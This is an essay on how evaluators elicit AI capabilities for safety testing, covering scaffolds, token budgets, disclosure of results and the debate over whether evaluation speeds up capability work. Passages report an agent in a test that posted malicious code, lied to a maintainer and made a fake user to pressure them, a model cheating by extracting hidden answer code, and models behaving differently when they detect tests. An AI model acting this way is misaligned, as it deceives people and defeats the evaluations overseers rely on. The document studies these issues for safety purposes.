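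The researchers then told Opus that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, and gave it general advice about testing different ideas and running controlled comparisons. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever Opus submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with the best prompt so far, its predecessor's summary and all the earlier test results. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every allowance tested. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced Opus, telling it that the task was learnable was alone enough to raise the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

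Demands for more effort worked less well. In one version, the scaffold answered each submission with an instruction to keep improving. In 13 of 15 runs, Opus eventually replied that it had reached a plateau or run out of useful ideas, although it had used less than half its allowance on average. In another version, the scaffold rejected submissions until Opus had used 95% of the allowance, and Opus used the rest on large batches of poems from prompts it had already tested. Neither a manager agent that divided the work among helpers nor a long instruction to try hard improved the results.

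The two successful changes differ in how far an evaluator could rely on them for other tasks. The researchers knew that a very good prompt existed, so they could truthfully tell Opus that it did. Someone testing whether a model can develop a new kind of cyberattack doesn't know whether the task is possible. Fresh starts don't require such knowledge, but they use more compute. In runs with an allowance of 1,000 scores, resetting or compacting the record led Opus to use about 2.4 times as many tokens. It improved about as much per token as before but worked for longer, so part of the scaffold's apparent benefit comes from extra inference compute. The researchers tested only one kind of task.

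### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds using the same models and questions. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models answered 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each. One scaffold, ReAct, had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second had it write a complete plan and then carry it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

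The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold because they would need less help.

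The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may be due to the tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, and a written plan may help less when a model already reasons at length before it acts.

Earlier work that Starace cites found a gap of similar size in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Starace also cites Ndzomga's evaluation of 33 scaffolds, in which the models' scores varied with the scaffold but their ranking stayed stable. A stable ranking may be enough for a customer choosing between two products, but applying a safety framework requires the score itself to determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

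A larger scaffold isn't necessarily better. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has about 100 lines of code and one tool. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are similar to those of systems a thousand times its size, although the scores come from different models and dates. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the large products differ from the small one mainly in safety controls, error recovery, cost management and room for extensions. If they are right, a developer could share a simple scaffold that elicits most of a model's programming ability and still withhold most of what it sells.

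### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Evaluators can also let the model work for longer with the same scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, measured how much this helps. The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, or standard tests, using one simple scaffold. The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The researchers then calculated how the models would score if the same number of tokens were divided among ten shorter runs and a task counted as solved if any of those runs succeeded.

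| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Points gained from the larger budget | Points gained from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
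| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The small gains have different explanations. Evaluators already give models 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so 30 million may add little. On HealthBench the models stopped improving almost at once, perhaps because the questions depend on medical knowledge that extra tokens can't supply, though the researchers could not rule out the scaffold or the grading as the cause. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain amounts to about one and a half more of them solved.

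Repeated attempts help more when the user can tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the smaller figure overstates the benefit, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right, including one the model later abandoned. The value of the ten short runs also depends on recognizing the right answer. A programmer can test ten versions of a repair, but a patient has no comparable way to check ten different medical opinions. In a small trial, however, McFadyen and colleagues found that another model could often pick out a good answer on some of the benchmarks.

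Newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also tended to score higher than older ones when the budget was large, mostly because they solved harder problems and did so more reliably. An evaluator who kept to last year's budget could therefore miss more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. This matters for hacking, among other areas. McFadyen and colleagues drew on earlier results from 71 hacking exercises, in which all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

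### Two scores for the same model

The largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize's figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also stresses that only the adapted scaffold produced the perfect score.

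The standard scaffold gives all models the same minimal interface. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it wrote. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long records.

With the adapted scaffold, which preserved the model's reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's score depended little on how much reasoning ARC Prize told it to do. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, and the best standard run cost about $26,000. On the games that both setups solved, the adapted scaffold used 49% fewer tokens. So the gain did not come from using more inference compute, unlike part of the gain from fresh starts.

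The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both scores on the day OpenAI launched the model. ARC Prize regards them as measuring different things. The standard score compares models from rival companies under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapted score measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

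According to The Decoder, OpenAI retested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI used its ordinary developer interface and turned on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that compacts old text. Discarding a model's reasoning after every move looks like what METR calls a spurious failure, and any customer could fix it by changing a setting. A safety evaluator should care mainly about the score with these settings on, because customers already have them.

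Scaffolds that the model's developer didn't build can also produce gains this large. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building commercial agents, scored 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16%. The kit came out of product development, yet it did what an evaluator's elicitation is supposed to do.

### When a gain depends on the starting point

A large gain can also mean the first measurement was poor. In autumn 2026, a blog post described how GPT-6 Astra had changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that anyone can download. The model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that readers might think Astra had found the fix just by looking at the weights, when it had written Python programs to do the work.

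Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) attributes the sixfold gain to fixing a known fault in the model's reasoning mode. The original model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems, and Astra's edit to the weights reduced this to 33.1%. But Qwen's developers ship the model with reasoning mode switched off, and with that default setting the unedited model already scores between 44% and 52%, roughly the same as the edited one. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck repeating itself, the score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

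The same reasoning helps explain why the figures in this field differ so much. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released was already a competent agent, and METR added 8 points. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold withheld something the models relied on, and restoring it added 30 points or more. The gain from a technique depends as much on what the model lacked beforehand as on the technique itself, so an evaluator who reports only the gain leaves out information needed to interpret it.

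### Which techniques carry over

Scaffolds that supply tools and memory seem to transfer well between models. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated process repeatedly improved the scaffold of an agent that started with only a terminal. The resulting agent solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified, and its scaffold also worked with models from other families. Most of the improvement came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code connecting them to the model. Changing the general instructions alone did not help.

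Commercial practice supports this. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the makers of Devin, a separate coding agent, put the model into their existing scaffold and reported immediately better results. Developers also copy one another. Within a few months in 2026, Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, which are points where customers can insert their own commands, and added a feature that imports Claude Code users' sessions and settings. Ideas about how a model should work can also spread. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose small open model played each game by writing and running Python programs, much as an earlier scaffold had done. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

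The effects of prompts are less predictable. Telling a model that a task was learnable helped both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but only on the hidden-judge task. Davidson and colleagues noted that some techniques, including step-by-step prompting, worked only once models were large enough. Making several short attempts, by contrast, has become less useful as models improve.

Methods of dividing up the work may be the hardest to transfer between models. In Starace's tests, the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Claude models, but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did best with the scaffold that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and that pairing was also the cheapest in the study. If Anthropic had given Google its best scaffold for these questions, Google would still have had to run its own tests to learn that a different one suited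 Gemini better.

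## The argument that adequate evaluation is capability research

A scaffold that works with several companies' models can help all of them, regardless of who built it or why. Some critics conclude that evaluators cannot do their job properly without also doing capability research. In an online exchange in 2025, Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued that evaluators either fail to find what a model can do and create unwarranted confidence in its safety, or find it by publicly developing better ways to get results from models. He was criticising METR and AI Village, a public project in which AI agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals.

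The dilemma grew out of a wider worry about "overhang", meaning abilities that a model already has but nobody has yet brought out. Willison (2023) posted a comment on GPT-4 that used the term in this sense and added that nobody therefore knew the full extent of the model's plausible misuses. Alfour thinks the overhang in leading models is large because companies move on to the next model before they have explored the current one. If so, a model could be well past a safety threshold before a test showed it. Alfour also accepts that studying the overhang has a downside, because techniques that improve an old model would probably improve newer ones too.

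Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A test is reassuring only if the evaluators bring out as much as later users will.
2. To do that, evaluators need methods as good as the best commercial ones.
3. Methods that good also improve commercially valuable work.
4. The methods reach developers, who use them.

If all four hold, every evaluation either gives false reassurance or helps someone build a stronger product.

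### Must a test match what later users achieve?

Alfour argues that to avoid overestimating safety, evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than both today's research engineers and those of the next two, five or ten years.

Evaluators can leave a safety margin instead of predicting all this. METR (2024) recommends one to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next evaluation, and improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can do tasks that take a person eight hours. Evaluators find that a model can do two-hour tasks, and estimate that better methods could at most double that within a year. Even if they missed half of what the model can do, four hours is still below the threshold, so the decision to release it is right.

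A scoring rule can also include a safety margin. For an early threshold in Anthropic's policy, METR helped draft a method that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, with about $1,000 of inference compute per task. The low pass mark accounts for users who retry a task until the model succeeds.

Evaluators can also limit how long a result applies. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR extrapolated trends aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered if those trends held. That conclusion doesn't require predicting what engineers will be able to do in 2035, but someone has to test again after six months.

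But evaluators need some idea of how large the margin should be, and they get it mainly by trying to elicit more capability. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". METR could not rule out a break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough, and relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. When METR tested OpenAI's earlier o1 model, it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Expiry dates are also of little use for a model with published weights, since nobody can recall it when the date arrives.

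The margin also shrinks as models improve. In the example above, a model measured at five hours would no longer be clearly below the threshold, and the evaluators would need a more exact measurement. OpenAI was in roughly this position with GPT-6 Astra, when it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. So the premise is too strong for a model far below a threshold, but becomes more plausible as the model approaches it.

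### Do evaluators need the best commercial methods?

Several people in the 2025 exchange thought evaluators could add little to what developers had already done. They pointed to METR's work on GPT-4, in which OpenAI's post-training improved performance about three times as much as METR's efforts did. One participant guessed that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers had used much more reinforcement learning to bring out abilities.

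The same participant suggested a way to limit the remaining gap without inventing a better scaffold. Evaluators could look at how well a model does on the kinds of task developers train it hardest on, and assume it could do equally well on messier ones. For example, if a model can complete four-hour programming tasks but only one-hour research tasks, they would treat it as capable of four-hour research tasks.

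Alfour replied that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor exist for a reason, and that METR is not in the business of building them. METR (2026) later tested whether the commercial scaffolds were better. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons, the length of task a model can handle, with those it had measured using its own general-purpose scaffolds. These were the simple ReAct scaffold for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals.

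Neither commercial scaffold clearly outperformed the one it was compared with. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if there were no difference. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, although that difference was not statistically significant either. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result.

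METR's explanation is that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a report to a user who did not exist, offering to make further changes. METR also thought small changes to the commercial scaffolds might help moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might do better in it. But METR's earlier trials with other models had also found no major improvement. For tasks like these, evaluators may well need methods as good as the commercial ones, but a fairly simple scaffold meets that standard.

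Evaluators can also use methods that others have already developed. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators with several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds should run them all and use the best, or justify choosing only some. A developer that gives an evaluator its strongest version makes a better test possible without anyone having to invent a new method.

Borrowing works less well where no mature product exists. Anthropic blamed inadequate prompts and tools for many of the mistakes Claude made while running a small shop. One participant in the exchange guessed that such experiments had received at most a tenth of the scaffolding work that went into Claude Code. The person who thought the overhang had not grown still found it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make models much more helpful to someone developing biological weapons. The large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores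 on ARC-AGI-3 is another reason not to assume that any reasonable scaffold is good enough.

### Does elicitation for one harm improve products?

Work on a specific danger may have few other uses. An evaluator studying biological weapons might fine-tune a model on expert answers about one pathogen and write detailed instructions for one laboratory procedure. A company that sells accounting software would gain nothing from either. A drug company might gain something, but probably less than it would from work aimed at its own problems.

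Hacking is a harder case because finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same skills as repairing one. Better memory, better error recovery, and most fixes for what METR calls spurious failures would help with both.

Even so, a method that raises a test score may improve a product by less. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. If a new scaffold raised the number of passing changes from 60 in 100 to 70, and maintainers would accept half in each case, the number a customer could use would rise only from 30 to 35. An attacker needs code that works once, but a company also wants code that its programmers can maintain, so an evaluator who optimises only for successful attacks may leave much of the product work undone.

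### Do the methods spread?

The dilemma concerns public work, but evaluators can keep their methods private. METR, for example, left the details of its agents out of its 2023 report on testing GPT-4 and Claude.

However, leaving a method out of a paper does not guarantee that it stays private. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in November 2026 that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thought these actors had enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. An elicitation scaffold stored alongside that work would be just as exposed.

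How much a leak matters depends on whether others would soon have found the method anyway. Christiano pointed out in 2023 that people independently discovered step-by-step prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release. A commenter gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that a member of the public set up with destructive goals. If people are going to build such an agent anyway, an evaluator does good by trying it first under controlled conditions. Building a better one, or building it much earlier, is less clearly good. The commenter also warned about large companies each building something because they expect the others to, which could make the excuse that it would have happened anyway self-fulfilling.

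### Christiano's case for sharing anyway

Christiano argued in 2023 that sharing information about AI capabilities would reduce risk, although it might speed up AI development. At the time he led the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and he wrote at the evaluation team's request but in a personal capacity. His argument covered test tasks, results and descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. It also covered agent designs that might slightly improve on the state of the art, when these were hard to separate from the results.

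Part of the case was Christiano's view that an agent made of steps a person could follow was safer than a larger model with equal abilities, because people could see what it was doing and intervene. He also thought neglecting agents was dangerous. If companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, a small later investment in agents could produce a sudden jump in abilities. Improving agents early would use up some of the easy gains and slow progress later, when time would be more valuable.

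Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and that a later day would be worth about twice as much for technical safety work. If c is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect in present-day terms is

c × v − 1

With c = 0.5 and v = 2 this is zero, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Christiano was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to +0.8. For government policy, a later day might be worth far more than two days now, which would favour acting early. Christiano tentatively guessed that faster progress on agents was good overall, but strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

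The other part of the case was that a better understanding of what AI can do reduces risk, whether or not agents are safe. Developers who underestimate a model will spend too little on security, and governments respond to what they know AI can do. Christiano believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. On that guess, if better understanding cut the risk by 20%, faster progress would add back 2 to 4 percentage points. The people advancing AI already had a good sense of what their models could do, so most of the new information would go to outsiders.

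The claim that agents were safe drew the most criticism. One commenter expected developers to train agents end to end, with reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, rather than assemble them from steps that people could check. The commenter considered this among the worst ways to build AI for safety, but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good. Another objected that early work on agents also teaches people how to build them, so they can exploit a stronger model sooner once it arrives. A third worried that companies would compete for the highest score on a dangerous-capability test, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model.

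### How the 2023 case has fared

Christiano had thought that agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking (getting high scores in ways the trainers did not intend) appeared. On this view, even the models of 2023 would avoid a plan that people would find unacceptable. In November 2026, Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, writes that AI systems are learning to game their grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub during a test by AISI. The agent then lied to the software's maintainer and created a fake user to pressure them.

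This example shows deception in pursuit of a task, but does not by itself show that the agent learned the behaviour by gaming a reward. It is strong evidence against the idea that agents would rule out unacceptable plans. The commenter who expected end-to-end training was also largely right, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's current view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent model under control.

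Other parts of the 2023 case have held up better. Agents still write out their reasoning and use terminals and files much as people do. Christiano had warned that developers might wrongly assume a model could not tell a test from real use. In November 2026 he told an audience that models were adjusting to what they thought an evaluator was looking for, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. That month METR published work on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Anyone who had relied on the assumption Christiano warned about would have been too confident in their results.

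The estimate that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harms is still a guess, but the debate over METR's chart of new models' time horizons gives some indirect evidence. One critic called it close to the last benchmark they would want companies to optimise, because high scores require long independent work on tasks relevant to AI research. A METR researcher replied that companies were already aiming for AI that improves AI, while the public had not yet understood this. The researcher argued that if the chart had mainly sped companies up, they would be asking METR how to build better agents, and customers would be choosing products by time horizon. An employee of an AI company said that the company's interest in such tasks had nothing to do with METR's benchmark. The researcher and the employee both had reasons to prefer that answer, but neither described a case in which the chart had changed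 what a developer built.

The overhang argument looks weaker now than it did in 2023. It assumed that agents were a neglected field, but companies have since worked on them heavily. Christiano had said that speeding up an area with high investment tends to give back no time later, which would make c zero or negative. Christiano also now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. If that is right, a day later is worth about as much as a day now, so v is close to 1 and the sum is negative for any c in the original range.

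Christiano has changed his advice accordingly. Constantin reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft and the improvements spread easily even in normal times. This advice concerns pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it does not contradict the case for publishing test results. But anyone who accepts it has good reason to be wary of sharing a training procedure among several companies, even as part of a safety evaluation.

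### If the argument succeeds only in part

Each objection to the argument applies in a different field. In programming, evaluators can mostly use existing scaffolds, so they add little to what developers can already do. For biological weapons, evaluators may need new methods, but fewer customers would want them. The argument is most convincing for general skills that are still immature, such as keeping an agent on course for several days or operating unfamiliar software, because better methods for eliciting these skills would reveal more about what an attacker could do and would also benefit almost every customer.

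In those areas, evaluators can still choose a wider margin over a better method. A developer may then have to add safeguards to a model that does not need them, or delay its release. A better elicitation method would narrow the margin and avoid some of these safeguards and delays, so developers have a commercial reason to want one even if it never goes into a product.

Christiano's case also supports some kinds of sharing more than others, because most of the benefits he describes come from informing people outside the companies. If two leading developers exchanged a scaffold in confidence, both might make faster progress, while governments and the public would learn nothing. Publishing what a model did in a test, without the scaffold, would inform outsiders and give competitors much less to copy.

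## Sharing results without sharing methods

Rival developers could share elicitation findings from dangerous-capability tests while withholding their elicitation methods. An elicitation finding is a statement of what a model could do under specified test conditions, such as "the model solved 60 of 100 hacking exercises with a terminal and four attempts at each". An elicitation method is a reusable prompt, scaffold, dataset or training procedure that brings out performance. This arrangement would work only if developers can separate the two and the findings are useful to people who don't have the methods.

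### From a verdict to the weights

The table lists the levels of detail a developer could give about a test, ordered by how easily a competitor could reuse the information. It uses the earlier example of a developer whose framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves half of 100 hacking exercises.

| What the developer discloses | Example | What a safety reader learns | What a competitor gains |
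|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The model passed the threshold | The framework requires extra safeguards | Knowledge that a model can reach this level |
| Score | 60 of 100 exercises | How far the model is past the threshold | A figure to compare with its own model's |
| Test conditions | A terminal, four attempts, 2 million tokens per attempt | Whether an attacker could afford the same setup | A hint about which resources are worth paying for |
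| Description of the technique | A second copy of the model diagnoses each failed command | Whether an attacker would need unusual skill | An idea it can rebuild |
| Prompts and transcripts | The exact instructions and a record of every attempt | Whether the failures were real or came from the setup | Text to copy, and examples to train on |
| Scaffold code | The program that ran the test | Whether the result holds up when someone repeats it | A working part for its own product |
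| Training data and weights | The solved exercises used for fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model | What the model does on tests the developer never ran | The improvement itself |

Safety readers probably learn most from the test conditions. A score of 60 means something different if each exercise cost $5 to run than if it cost $5,000. The same details help a competitor little, because terminals and repeated attempts are standard. A description of the technique would save a competitor real work, so reports can reasonably stop short of describing it.

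A description of a method saves a rival more work if most of the effort went into finding the idea rather than implementing it. Suppose a team spends ten weeks trying out ideas for a scaffold and two weeks building the one that works. A rival who reads a paragraph about the successful idea can skip the ten weeks. A description of the reward model that METR built for its GPT-4 agent would save a rival much less time, because the rival would still have to collect thousands of human ratings.

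Evaluators need transcripts to tell whether a model failed because it reasoned badly or because its instructions were cut off. But a competitor can also train on the transcripts, just as developers fine-tune small models on a larger model's explanations.

Even a list of failures has some commercial value. Researchers at AISI share negative results as well as positive ones with each other to avoid duplicating effort. If two rival companies did this, each would avoid spending money on approaches that had already failed for the other. For instance, a rival who knew that a manager agent had not helped in the experiment with the hidden poetry judge might not try one.

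### When a finding contains the method

In the same experiment, telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable tripled its score. Nobody could share this finding without sharing the method, because anyone who reads it can try the technique at once. The ARC-AGI-3 results are similar. To explain GPT-6 Astra's two scores, ARC Prize had to report that only one scaffold kept the model's reasoning between moves, a test condition from which an engineer can also learn what to change.

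A developer could report only that "a change to the prompt" had tripled the score. Competitors would then know that an easy gain existed, but they would have to find it themselves. The omission would matter more to safety readers, because they would not learn that the tester had to know beforehand that the task was possible. They might wrongly assume that every low score on a hacking test could triple.

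Short techniques are also hard to keep secret, since other people are likely to think of them. Until they do, evaluators who don't know the techniques will keep underestimating what their models can do. The case for publishing is therefore strong when a method can be described in a sentence, and much weaker when it took a team months to build.

### When the finding itself is dangerous

Some findings would help an attacker far more than a commercial rival. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods used to keep the internet secure. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before the models found them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access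 to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

The companies did publish enough for others to act on. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. A bank can therefore protect itself by moving to those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own moves in several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The US government received the details promptly, and the companies consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

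The public learned that AI models can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but not which weaknesses they found or how the researchers had set up the search. An attacker would most want to know the weaknesses, while a rival AI developer would probably be more interested in the setup. The table ranks information by commercial reuse, so its order is a poor guide to danger. For example, a sentence naming a broken algorithm would be only a test result, but it could do more damage than the code of an excellent scaffold.

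Even the limited announcement helps attackers a little, since they learn from it that such a search can succeed. The companies did not say why they withheld exact timelines, but it could be because the timelines might have shown attackers how much effort the search takes. But defenders need time to replace old systems, and they will not start without a warning. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

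### Why a score needs its test conditions

Commercial secrecy and security both give developers reasons to disclose less about their tests. But a reader who sees only a score can't tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting test results on models' chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, each of which a report can satisfy fully, partly or not at all. The researchers revised the standard after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

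Three of the criteria concern elicitation. A developer should identify the versions of the model it tested, list the safeguards that were active, and describe how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. A short account of the prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold earns partial credit on the third criterion. Full credit requires much more detail, including how the evaluators designed their prompts, what data they used for any fine-tuning, what limits they set on time or tokens, and, if possible, example prompts. Neither level of credit requires the developer to publish scaffold code or weights.

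McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented model. It scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with that scaffolding, a higher resource limit and the best of five answers. In another of their examples, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. If the same threshold applied here, the model would fall below it on the standard test but exceed it on the most thorough one.

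A safety reader can see from these three numbers how sensitive the result is to elicitation, but a rival can't learn how to build the scaffold from the words "additional scaffolding". Developers could report results this way far more often without revealing any secrets. The reader still can't judge whether an attacker could build a similar scaffold. The last test also changed two things at once, so the reader can't tell whether the extra resources or the choice among five answers mattered more.

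STREAM protects proprietary methods in two other ways. A developer can leave out commercially sensitive or hazardous details and still get credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, that vouches for the work in the report. And an evaluator who uses an open-source scaffold, such as the ReAct agent in AISI's Inspect software, only has to name it. Rivals already have access to that scaffold, so naming it reveals no proprietary method. METR found that commercial coding products did not clearly outperform its own general-purpose scaffolds, which suggests that a public scaffold may often be good enough, at least for programming.

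### What developers and academics leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three reports were from spring 2025 and predated the standard. Of the 23 criteria that applied, at least one report met 16 fully or in part. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation.

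Reed and colleagues suggest that the developers may have wanted to avoid helping attackers or giving away something commercially valuable. They also allow that the developers may not have thought about it. They advised developers to publish as much as possible and show the rest to a third party. They had chosen these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies were probably disclosing less. But three reports from one season are weak evidence of practice in late 2026, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had been improving.

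One of their examples shows how a small, harmless detail can change the meaning of a score. On a virology test, o3 and OpenAI's earlier o1 model both scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had used a version with a single correct answer per question. SecureBio, an organisation that helped design the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show the difference. OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, but SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so readers at the time had no second pair of scores for comparison.

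Sometimes a score depends on details that developers would be more reluctant to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. METR also believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. To interpret the score, a reader would therefore need the rule for counting cheating and probably the prompts.

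Commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation for missing details, because academic papers omit them too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers evaluating language models that appeared between January 2022 and April 2026. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. The test date appeared in 18.4% of full texts. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts framed their conclusions as about "AI" in general.

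The models in these papers were also often out of date. On an index of model ability from the research group Epoch AI, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The researchers had to estimate many of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the estimates may account for part of the 10.45-point gap.

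Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how weaknesses in a test can compound. If a test falls short in nine respects, and each leaves the model with 90% of its performance, the test shows only about 39% (0.9^9) of what the model can do. This assumes that the nine effects are independent, which they point out is a simplification, since more computing power, for example, can partly make up for a poor scaffold. They did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the papers reached the wrong conclusion.

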